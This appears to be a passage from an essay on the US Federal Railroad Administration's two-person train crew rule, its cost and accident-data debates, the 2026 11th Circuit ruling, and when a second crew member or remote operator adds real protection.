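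Better accident records would help only slowly. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FRA to add the number of crew members in the controlling cab to its accident form, which gave only the total on the train. But the largest railways run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so one-person trains belong mostly to smaller railways. Comparing one-person trains with the rest would partly measure differences between the railways, just as comparing well and poorly staffed hospitals partly measures differences between the hospitals.

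Opponents of the rule point to one-person trains' safety record so far, as in the National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*. A clean record is weak evidence when disasters are rare, and Uber's 50,000 drives along the same route were weak evidence for the same reason. The Association of American Railroads called the rule an "overreach" into matters that railways and unions had settled by collective bargaining, according to Trains' *Regulatory News Wire top stories of 2024, No. 9* (2024).

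The railways also argued that the FRA had ignored labour costs. The FRA's 2024 estimate was $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for obtaining and keeping exceptions. It included no extra wages because the FRA reasoned that railways already using two people would not have to hire anyone. The railways do, however, lose the wages they could save by moving to one person. The FRA's 2016 estimate, which included the cost of preventing or delaying such moves, was as high as $27.7 million. The rule therefore adds few people to today's trains and mainly stops crews from shrinking further, after a fall from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s.

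On 11 August 2026, the court upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority had to decide whether the FRA had acted reasonably, which is easier to show than that two people are safer than one. It held that the FRA did not have to wait for enough crashes to give statistical certainty. This is a sensible standard for rare disasters, but it leaves open whether two people are safer.

The rule remains in force, and the Trump administration defended it in court, according to the engineers' union BLET. The case may not be over, because railway groups asked the full 11th Circuit in September to rehear it (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

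### When a second person adds protection

In the clearest successes in the FRA's evidence, a second person could do something the first could not. A former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the train's horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and warned the child off, and the engineer could stay at the controls. In such a case, a second person adds protection even if both people notice the danger at the same moment.

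Extra people can also help after an accident. At Casselton, North Dakota, in 2013, an oil train hit a derailed grain train. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three. Crew members kept the oil fire from getting out of control. The FRA argued in 2016 that one person could not have done as much. In 2019 it argued that one person with a well-planned emergency procedure could have managed a similar response. The second argument depends on help from elsewhere arriving in time, which the company would need to test.

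A second person helps much less against a mistake that both people are likely to make. The pilots at Lexington were talking to each other in the same cockpit, and both were wrong about where they were. Two railway workers at Nantes might both have believed that seven hand brakes would hold the train. A third person with the same training and information might not have corrected either mistake.

A colleague can more easily catch lapses such as watching a phone or falling asleep, because they only have to notice the other person. A device such as the gaze camera in Uber's later test cars can do part of this job, but someone has to respond to its alerts and check that it stays on. The colleague also has to be working at the time. Skyguide's resting controller offered no protection until somebody woke or called them.

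In a remote operations centre, as in checking biometric matches, a second officer adds little if they start from the first officer's proposed answer. A second officer who has a different camera view, or who is on the phone with a passenger, has information that could show the first officer was wrong. A rule requiring a second officer as a safeguard would therefore need to specify what that officer must be able to see and whether they can stop the car without the first officer's agreement.
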